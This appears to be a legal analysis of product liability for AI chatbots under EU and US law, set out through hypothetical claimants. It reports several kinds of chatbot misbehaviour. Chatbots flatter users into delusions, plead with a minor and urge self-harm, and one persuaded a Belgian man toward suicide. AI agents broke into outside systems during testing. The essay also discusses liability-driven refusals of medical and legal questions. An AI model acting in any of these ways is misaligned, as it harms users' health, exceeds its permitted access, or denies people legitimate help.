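On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. Two Austrian courts rejected her claim, and the country's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether the error made the newspaper a defective product.

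In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product under the previous Product Liability Directive. The judges saw the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. They reasoned that the advice was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics because it was unrelated to how the paper was presented or used. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, makes the same distinction as the Ninth Circuit in the mushroom guide case: a publisher would be strictly liable for ink that burned readers' skin but not for the words. *Product Liability for Information products*, a case note by Piotr Machnikowski, accepts the result but not every argument for it.

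A company can argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is the same kind of thing. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) expected AI companies to try this. The judgment helps them because the Court excluded strict liability even for the article's author, so a claimant cannot defeat the argument just by replying that the chatbot composed the advice itself. The Court also stressed that the advice concerned the use of another physical item, which is also true of a chatbot's advice about a medicine.

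The other reading starts from an earlier sentence in recital 13, which recognises that software is "capable of causing damage through its execution". On this view, a chatbot's answer is part of what the program does when it runs. The Court's own reasoning supports this view. A wrong recipe does not make a newspaper defective, but a chatbot exists to produce answers, so a tendency to produce dangerous ones is a characteristic of the chatbot.

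The European Law Institute takes this second view and applies it to three versions of the horseradish case on a social media platform:

- The platform shows a user's post with the wrong time in it. The platform only displayed the information, so it is in the newspaper's position.
- The platform's AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong. The platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system.
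- Many posts have the right time, but faulty training has taught the algorithm to favour the longest treatment. The platform wrote nothing, yet its software caused the injury, so liability is possible.

The second reading is better. The legislators' examples of information are all fixed files that somebody made and a computer merely stores or shows. Recital 17 also treats the supply of live traffic data as part of a product, although that data is plainly information. A company could fairly object that almost everything a chatbot produces is information, so this reading would leave the exclusion with very little effect on chatbots, even though the legislators put AI systems and information in the same recital. The Court of Justice will have to decide, and until it does, the man with the two medicines cannot be sure that his claim will get past the first step.

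### Diagnosed illness counts, lost money does not

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which is the Directive's largest advantage for people harmed by conversations with AI. The fifteen-year-old with diagnosed depression has a covered injury, and he does not have to meet American requirements for emotional harm claims, such as having been in physical danger.

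Under Recital 21, psychological damage counts only if a doctor certifies it, it affects the person's general state of health, and it is serious enough that it could require treatment. The European Law Institute warns that this may be narrower than some national laws, because it excludes distress that does not meet these conditions. The recital refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which lists gaming disorder but no specific disorder of chatbot use. Someone who alleges only dependence on a chatbot would need a doctor to certify a recognised condition.

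A successful claimant recovers all material losses that follow from the injury, including treatment costs and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The Directive provides for compensation only, so a European claimant in K.G.M.'s position could not use it to obtain punitive damages.

Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not "by themselves" give rise to liability. American courts reach much the same result through the economic loss rule. The distinction can look arbitrary because it lets a worker recover a year's wages lost to an illness that a chatbot helped to cause, but not a year's wages lost because software ranked the worker too low.

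### The safety the public may expect

Under article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectation is that of the public at large, not of the particular claimant. The Directive does not divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects.

This resembles California's consumer-expectations test, but it depends on the safety people are entitled to expect rather than what they actually expect. Even if a company shows that people expect chatbots to make mistakes, a judge can hold that they are entitled to something better when the subject is suicide. Many American states require a claimant to show that the company could have built the product differently, but the European Law Institute thinks the directive does not. The Institute also reports a dispute, which the Court of Justice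 has not settled, over whether judges may weigh a design's risks against its benefits. If they may not, the company loses its main argument about false alarms and interrupted users, which is that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of stricter safeguards.

Judges have to take all the circumstances into account, and several of those that article 7 lists favour claimants against chatbot companies:

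- Foreseeable use includes some misuse. Recital 31 gives the behaviour of children as an example, so a company can hardly be surprised when a teenager lies about his age or says that his questions are for a story.
- The needs of the intended users matter. An app for teenagers has to be safer than one for adults.
- Judges must consider a product's ability to go on learning after release. Under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
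- Some products exist to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, and failing at that task counts against them. A drug-interaction checker fits this description, but a general chatbot does not.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that, on one reading of the Commission's original proposal, a therapy chatbot that suddenly advised self-harm would have been beyond its maker's control. The rule on learning in the final text makes that reading very hard to defend.

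Warnings protect companies less under the directive than in some American states. Under Recital 31, as under the 1998 Restatement, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The way a company presents its product still influences what the public may expect, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes can offer some protection.

Article 7 also helps companies by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. Scott Winters could cite OpenAI's newer model in California, but a European judge could not find a defect on that basis alone. A judge may, however, consider a company's own safety interventions, so a European claimant could cite a step like OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering update in April 2025 as evidence.

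### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, as in the United States. The Directive helps the claimant do this because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence.

Under article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court may require the company to compile new documents from its records and to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. American lawyers can usually demand far more, including internal discussions like those in K.G.M.'s case. A European claimant needs such material less because she does not have to prove carelessness. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, which could include her medical records and the rest of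 her conversations.

Article 10 adds rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that the court takes as proved unless the company disproves them.

| What happens or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might arise with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withholds its tests on conversations about suicide |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | It keeps no logs although the law requires them |
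| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | A character urges a child to hurt himself |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | There is no safeguard for users in crisis, and one of them harms himself |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof would mean explaining how the model works inside |

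The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, so a court applying the directive would have presumed that the bottle that injured Gladys Escola was defective. This presumption works for a chatbot only if people agree on what the chatbot should never do.

The last row matters most for AI. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity and does not require the claimant to explain an AI system's characteristics, but she must still show that the defect is a "likely" cause. National laws often demand a high degree of probability, according to the recital, so this relaxes the standard. But the legislators did not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, European claimants would face roughly the same standard as American ones, except that the company would then have to disprove the link. If judges accept a lower probability,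 a claimant could succeed on evidence that would fail in California. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor who later co-wrote the European Law Institute's paper, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cannon" because nobody could predict how national courts would apply it.

Liability for a user's suicide remains largely a matter for national law, because EU law does not define the causal link and member states differ on when a person's own decision breaks it. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after a chatbot, according to Bertuzzi, convinced him to sacrifice himself to reduce his carbon footprint. The same conversation could lead to liability in one member state but not in another, which is close to the American position on superseding causes.

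### The company's defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, for example because a shop dropped it. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. Under article 4, a manufacturer has control while it can supply updates. A company that runs its chatbot on its own computers will therefore almost never have this defence.

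The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science at the time. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company had control of the product. If a companion app comes out in 2027, researchers show in 2028 that its memory feature feeds delusions, and a user falls ill in 2029, the company cannot rely on what scientists knew in 2027. The defence also does not cover known defects that a company cannot fix. Chatbots are well known to state falsehoods with confidence, so a company cannot use the defence just because it does not know how to stop them. In an American state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the same company would have a good defence. Under the directive, it must argue that the public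 is not entitled to expect perfect answers.

Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability, so OpenAI's sole-risk clause and its cap on damages would have no effect on a claim under the Directive. A court may still reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party's act contributed to the harm. This rule on third parties would help the family of someone attacked by a chatbot's user, provided national law accepts that the defect was also a cause.

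The Directive contains nothing like Section 230. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, protects companies that host other people's content, but the European Law Institute thinks this protection covers only passive intermediaries, not AI that shapes what people see. Free expression is a fundamental right in the EU too, but European courts are generally more willing than American ones to weigh it against other interests, such as health.

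The claimant also has a wide choice of defendants. If the boy's companion app runs on another company's model, and a defect in the model made the app defective, he can recover full compensation from either company. A business that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

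### Four claims in a German court

Suppose four people in Germany use AI software that comes on the market in 2027, and each of them is worse off for it.

The first is a 26-year-old man who talks to a general chatbot for hours every night. It agrees that his neighbours are watching him. In the third month a hospital admits him and diagnoses psychosis. His injury clearly qualifies. The exclusion of information is a weak defence against his claim, because he complains of how the chatbot behaved over months, not of one false sentence. Given OpenAI's published estimates, the company will struggle to argue that it could not foresee users like him. He can ask for the company's tests on flattery and delusion.

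He would have difficulty proving causation. The presumption about typical damage rests mainly on similar cases, and courts have not yet decided any. He would have to use the presumption for cases that are difficult to prove and persuade the judge that the defect was a likely cause. His messages would show whether the delusion grew with the chatbot's encouragement or was fully formed before he first typed it. The company would argue for other causes, such as drugs, lost sleep or family history. He has a reasonable chance of success, better than he would have in most American states.

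The second is a woman who has just received methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The chatbot tells her to take it daily, and ten days later she is in hospital. Causation is easy to prove because any doctor can explain what the overdose did. The mistake is very similar to the one in *Krone*, which confused hours with minutes, so her claim depends almost entirely on how the court reads the exclusion of information. If the court treats the answer as the software's own operation, she probably wins, though the court may reduce her damages because she ignored the leaflet in the box. If it treats the answer as information, she has to prove carelessness.

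The third is a retired teacher who puts €60,000 into a bond after a chatbot tells him that the state guarantees it. The issuer then goes bankrupt. The chatbot may well be defective in the ordinary sense, but his claim fails because his loss is purely economic. His claim would also fail if an AI agent bought the bond for him, since, according to ActuIA, the seller of such an agent is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. He might have a stronger claim if the agent had deleted the only key to his private digital wallet, because that is a loss of data and a court could treat the missing coins as a resulting material loss.

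The fourth case is the nurse's, moved from an American hospital to a German one. EUbusiness uses a similar case, a job interview failed because of discriminatory AI recruitment software, to illustrate what the Commission's proposal did not cover. The final text does not cover it either. If the rejections caused her to develop diagnosed depression, she could argue that her claim no longer rests on discrimination "by itself". She would then need to show that the ranking software was unsafe for her health, and few judges would consider a bad ranking a safety defect. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. She would have to rely on discrimination law.

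### Old products, new updates

The Directive as first published applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. The 1985 directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the new Directive's date to 8 December.

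Products already on the market stay under the old law, which never mentioned software. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software, and Mantrov thought it did not. It therefore matters a great deal whether later changes to a chatbot launched in 2025 bring it under the new rules.

Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified, whether through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, counts as newly released on the day of the change. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold for a substantial modification, article 4 sets a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The table shows how this applies to updates in 2027.

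| Update to a chatbot launched in 2025 | Unforeseen change in performance or purpose? | New or greater danger? | New law applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch for a security hole | No | No | No |
| A better filter for users in crisis | Perhaps | No | No |
| Retraining that unexpectedly makes it flatter users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A romantic character with long-term memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same character, already foreseen in the 2025 risk assessment | No | Yes | Probably not |

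The last row shows an odd result, in which a company that planned a risky feature from the start may stay under the older, weaker law. This advantage will not last long for most chatbots, because companies replace their models often, and a court could easily treat a new model as a new product even if the app keeps its name. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any substantial modification or update after the cutoff date may bring a product under the new rules, but the Directive's text supports this only for substantial modifications and updates.

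It is also unclear whether a chatbot released in 2025 is placed on the market again when a new customer signs up in 2027. Each new bottle a manufacturer sells is a separate product, even if the design is old, but an online service has no separate copy for each customer.

### Late member states

The member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and many were going to be late. Germany's parliament passed its new statute on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and there was still no government bill on 4 December. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed Bulgaria, Estonia and France as still preparing, and reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

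A country's delay in implementing the directive hurts claimants, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer cannot rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An Austrian court might therefore read the 1988 statute's rules on movable things to cover software, but it could not add a duty to disclose evidence. Someone who loses money because of the delay can try to sue the state, as the Court allowed workers of a bankrupt employer to do in *Francovich* (1991).

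Even states that transpose the directive on time will have different rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the national drafts already differed on the development-risk defence, compensation for non-material harm and how much a company must disclose. Any of these could decide a chatbot case. A family able to sue in more than one country would prefer one that compensates grief and denies companies the defence, and the law firm expects claimants to choose their courts accordingly.

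Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds his own tools with an AI coding assistant, argues that the directive's new liability rules matter more to small software firms like his than the EU's AI Act does. A one-person company that sells an app built on another company's AI model counts as a manufacturer under the directive, and it may be the easiest defendant for an injured customer to find.

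## Proposals to extend, replace or limit product liability

Americans still disagree about who should decide whether AI is a product. Some lawyers would leave the question to judges, while others want Congress or the states to write the rules. A third group thinks negligence, consumer protection and safety regulation already suit informational and psychological harms better than product liability does. Opponents of all three approaches fear that heavy liability would deprive the public of useful answers from AI.

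### Letting courts extend the doctrine

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that product liability can handle software that learns and changes. Her model is medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews many drugs and devices before sale and injured patients sue over dangers that the reviewers missed. Those suits reveal evidence that helps the agency regulate better.

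Courts have extended the law this way before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a wheel made of bad wood, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Earlier courts had mostly allowed such claims only for things like mislabelled poison.

Sharkey has also asked who is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, in cases involving Amazon. Amazon often neither makes nor owns what it sells, but it can remove a dangerous item from its site and trace the buyers. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that the company could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer.

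A year later, the Texas Supreme Court refused to treat Amazon as a seller in a case over a toddler who had swallowed a battery. When judges extend a doctrine case by case, two injured people can therefore have different rights because they live in different states. Judges also need cases to decide, and AI companies have settled some of the most important ones. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes another difficulty: a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later, which makes it hard to treat the chatbot as having one fixed design.

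Supporters can reply that legislatures are slow too, and that judges can at least act on the facts of each case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently does not expect judges to do everything.

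### The bills before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define every AI system as a product. An injured person could sue the developer in federal court, and so could state and federal attorneys general. The claimant could win in any of four ways:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
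- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care.

The most radical part is the definition of harm. It covers physical injury and property damage, as product liability always has, but also emotional distress, distortion of a person's behaviour, and financial or reputational injury. The nurse's lost wages and the shopkeeper's tax fine would count as harm. This would remove the economic loss rule for AI but keep it for other products, such as trucks.

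Including harm to reputation creates a constitutional problem, because *Gertz* requires fault in defamation cases and the fourth route to liability does not. The bill states that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a First Amendment question by statute. The bill also does not mention Section 230.

The bill's drafting could also let claimants avoid having to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. That requirement refers only to the first route, for careless design, and does not apply if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The fourth route borrows its wording from section 402A and contains no such requirement, so a claimant with no alternative design to offer might choose it.

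Other provisions address arguments that companies have already made. The definition of a design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the behaviour in question. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. Risks would be presumed not to be obvious to anyone under 18, which weakens the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A company that uses someone else's AI would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts.

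The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises due process concerns. Those concerns are more serious for emotional distress than for deaths, because families could already sue over a death.

The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the Act, arguing that consumers have no clear way to hold AI companies accountable. Reason magazine's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system gives the critics some support because it covers software that facilitates decisions by any "algorithmic or computational methods", which could include a spreadsheet.

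The Senate had referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee but taken no further action by the summer of 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

In autumn 2026 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute to address AI agents that break into computer systems. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that operators would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face both for failing to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee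 tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only plans to introduce it.

Hawley told the subcommittee that AI agents are "a product", but his new bill would not help someone misled or made ill by a chatbot. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

A separate group of senators discussed a general duty of care in September. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

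That deal might have hurt claimants, because the draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan had helped to write an earlier House draft that would have suspended such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether such a federal law would also block ordinary injury claims would depend on its wording. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections.

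### California's two statutes

California has gone further than Congress, with two laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a company sued over harm allegedly caused by AI it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still raise any other defence, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

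AB 316 is a modest change, because judges would probably have rejected the argument without it, as the Canadian tribunal did in the Air Canada case. It also does not make AI a product or relieve the claimant of proving a defect or carelessness. It will matter more when an agent does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files.

Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service and most video game characters. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

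If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

This table applies the proposals to the three invented claimants, supposing that they all live in California.

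| Claimant | AI LEAD Act, if enacted | AB 316 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the two medicines | Removes the dispute over whether the chatbot is a product | Stops the company from blaming the AI | Little help, since a missing drug warning breaks none of its rules |
| The fifteen-year-old on the companion app | Recognises emotional distress as harm | The same | Helps if the operator had no suicide protocol, or knew his age and sent no reminders |
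| The nurse | Recognises lost income as harm | Stops the hospital and the vendor from blaming the AI | No help |

SB 243 leaves a large gap in the boy's case because it does not forbid messages that plead with the user. An earlier version would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision. The duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. Still, under the statute the boy does not have to prove that the app is defective, only that the operator broke a rule and that the violation injured him.

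### Relying on other law

K.G.M. won with an ordinary negligence claim. State attorneys general have used consumer protection law, and Ohm suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices in the same way. Courts already understand these laws and can apply them without deciding whether a conversation is a product.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating online companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. The idea fits companion chatbots well, because users confide in them and cannot see how their disclosures are used. Such duties may also withstand a free speech defence better than product liability, since courts have long let the law hold professionals accountable for what they tell their clients.

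Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users if it earns money from their attention. The objection applies to a companion app that profits when a boy stays up all night talking to it. Balkin's supporters can answer that this conflict of interest is why the duty of loyalty is needed, but a court would then have to decide how much of the business model the duty forbids.

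Safety regulation can apply before anyone gets hurt. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit minors to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). A ban would protect a child at risk better than a lawsuit years later. But it would also take companion apps away from teenagers they don't harm, and it would not help adults who develop delusions.

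Negligence requires claimants to prove carelessness. Consumer protection law often gives them only small sums, and enforcement can weaken when the government changes, as happened with disparate impact. Regulation can also reduce compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices barred patients from suing the maker under state law over the devices' safety. An AI company with a federal safety approval would probably ask for the same protection.

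SB 243 avoids much of this difficulty by combining a regulator's precise rules with a private right to sue. The AI LEAD Act would do something similar. It would treat a system that broke an applicable safety rule as defective, but a company that followed the rule could still be held liable.

### Keeping liability narrow

Some critics of broad liability, including Calvert, rely on the First Amendment. Others are more concerned that companies could try to avoid lawsuits by making chatbots refuse questions about medicine, law and suicide, which would most hurt people without a doctor or lawyer.

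There is some evidence that legal threats have this effect. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation. Blocking Hood's name prevents false accusations against him, but also prevents true answers about him and anyone else called Brian Hood.

Vaccines are a more serious precedent for limiting product liability. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven two of its three American makers out of the market, and the remaining maker estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits and set up a no-fault compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. The fund presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears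 within a set time. A similar fund for chatbots would need its own list of injuries, but the research on chatbots and mental illness is not good enough to write one.

The vaccine case also shows that over-deterrence is most likely when a maker bears the cost of every injury but collects only part of the benefit. A vaccinated child protects other children, whose parents pay the maker nothing for that protection. Chatbots may have the same problem, since most users pay nothing.

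The figures in this example are invented. A free chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines a year. The answers are worth $10 million to users before counting mistakes, and the company earns $500,000 from advertising. Mistakes injure two people a year, and each injury costs $2 million. Checking answers against a drug database would cost $200,000 and prevent one of the two injuries.

| Rule | What the company does to maximise its profit | Net benefit to everyone |
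|---|---|---|
| No liability | Answers without the check | $6 million |
| Liability for every harmful mistake | Stops answering, because it would lose $1.7 million even with the check | Nothing |
| Liability only if a worthwhile precaution is missing | Adds the check and keeps answering | $7.8 million |

The last rule is roughly what the law of design defects requires. It does better than immunity because it gives the company a reason to add the check, and better than automatic liability because the company keeps providing answers. Its drawbacks are that one injured user gets no compensation and that the result depends on courts correctly judging which precautions are worthwhile.

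The company in the middle row could also cover its losses by charging about 17 cents for each answer, which users value at a dollar. The argument about lost benefits is therefore strong for free services but much weaker for a companion app that costs $10 a month.

The cheapest cost avoider differs among the three claimants' cases. The company can stop the pleading messages at almost no cost, whereas the boy would have to resist them every night. The vendor can test its ranking software on thousands of applicants, while the nurse can't test it. The man with the medicines is the hardest case because he could have asked a pharmacist for free. But he would have to ask every time, while the company could connect the chatbot to a database once for everybody. For the many trivial questions whose answers people can easily check, the user is often the cheapest cost avoider.

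Traynor's case for strict liability assumed that a manufacturer could insure itself and spread the cost, but insurers have been wary of covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered wording that lets them exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims because insurers would not fully cover them. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London did begin to back specialist policies for chatbot errors in 2025, though.

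AI harms are difficult to insure because the losses may all come at once. Car accidents happen independently of each other, so an insurer can predict how many there will be. But a bad AI update reaches every user on the same day, as OpenAI's flattering one did.

A very large company can spread the cost without an insurer. Suppose it owes 1,000 people $3 million each in a year, the compensation K.G.M. received. The total is $3 billion, or $3.75 per user if it has 800 million users. If only one user in twenty pays for a subscription, the cost is $75 per subscriber, which is noticeable but not ruinous. A small developer cannot spread the cost this way, so wide liability without insurance could leave the market to the largest companies.

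Some proposals would protect companies from liability in return for transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 to shield AI developers from many suits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers met disclosure requirements. Such a shield makes sense when the user is a doctor who can check an AI's suggestion, but it would make little sense for a teenager, who cannot use a published test report to protect himself.

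The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with AI risks, proposes two model bills. The first supplements state product liability and tells courts to consider a developer's testing, security and means of human control when deciding whether a model is defective. The second imposes liability without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophic harm. This division is sensible because requiring a defect in ordinary cases protects useful answers, and few ordinary answers carry a risk of catastrophe.

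### Europe's abandoned directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the revised Product Liability Directive, to help people whom product liability leaves out. It would have covered fault-based claims by individuals and companies for any damage that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination.

The claimant would still have had to prove carelessness, but a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If the claimant proved a relevant breach, and it had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would also have presumed a causal link between the two. For systems outside the high-risk category, which includes most chatbots, the presumption of a causal link would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult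 to prove.

The nurse would have gained the most, because the EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and she could therefore have asked for the vendor's records. If the records showed that the vendor had broken its duty to check its data for bias, the court could have presumed that the breach affected her ranking. She would still have had to show that the ranking lost her the job. The retired teacher who bought the bad bond would have gained less, because his main difficulty is proving that anyone was careless.

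The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers how companies develop and test AI. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying that people blame the manufacturer when one explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right,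 replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

The phone charger comparison is a poor argument for a new law, because the revised Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product, like a charger. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is better, since that Directive applies only to products on the market. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate the people those companies harm, and parts of it are not yet in force.

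The division does not follow party lines exactly. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German in the same centre-right group as Kokalari, is among the members who see gaps in the law. At a summit in Dublin that month, Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, repeatedly said the AI Act is enough. Her view counts for more than the Parliament's because the Parliament can ask for a new liability law, but only the Commission can propose one.
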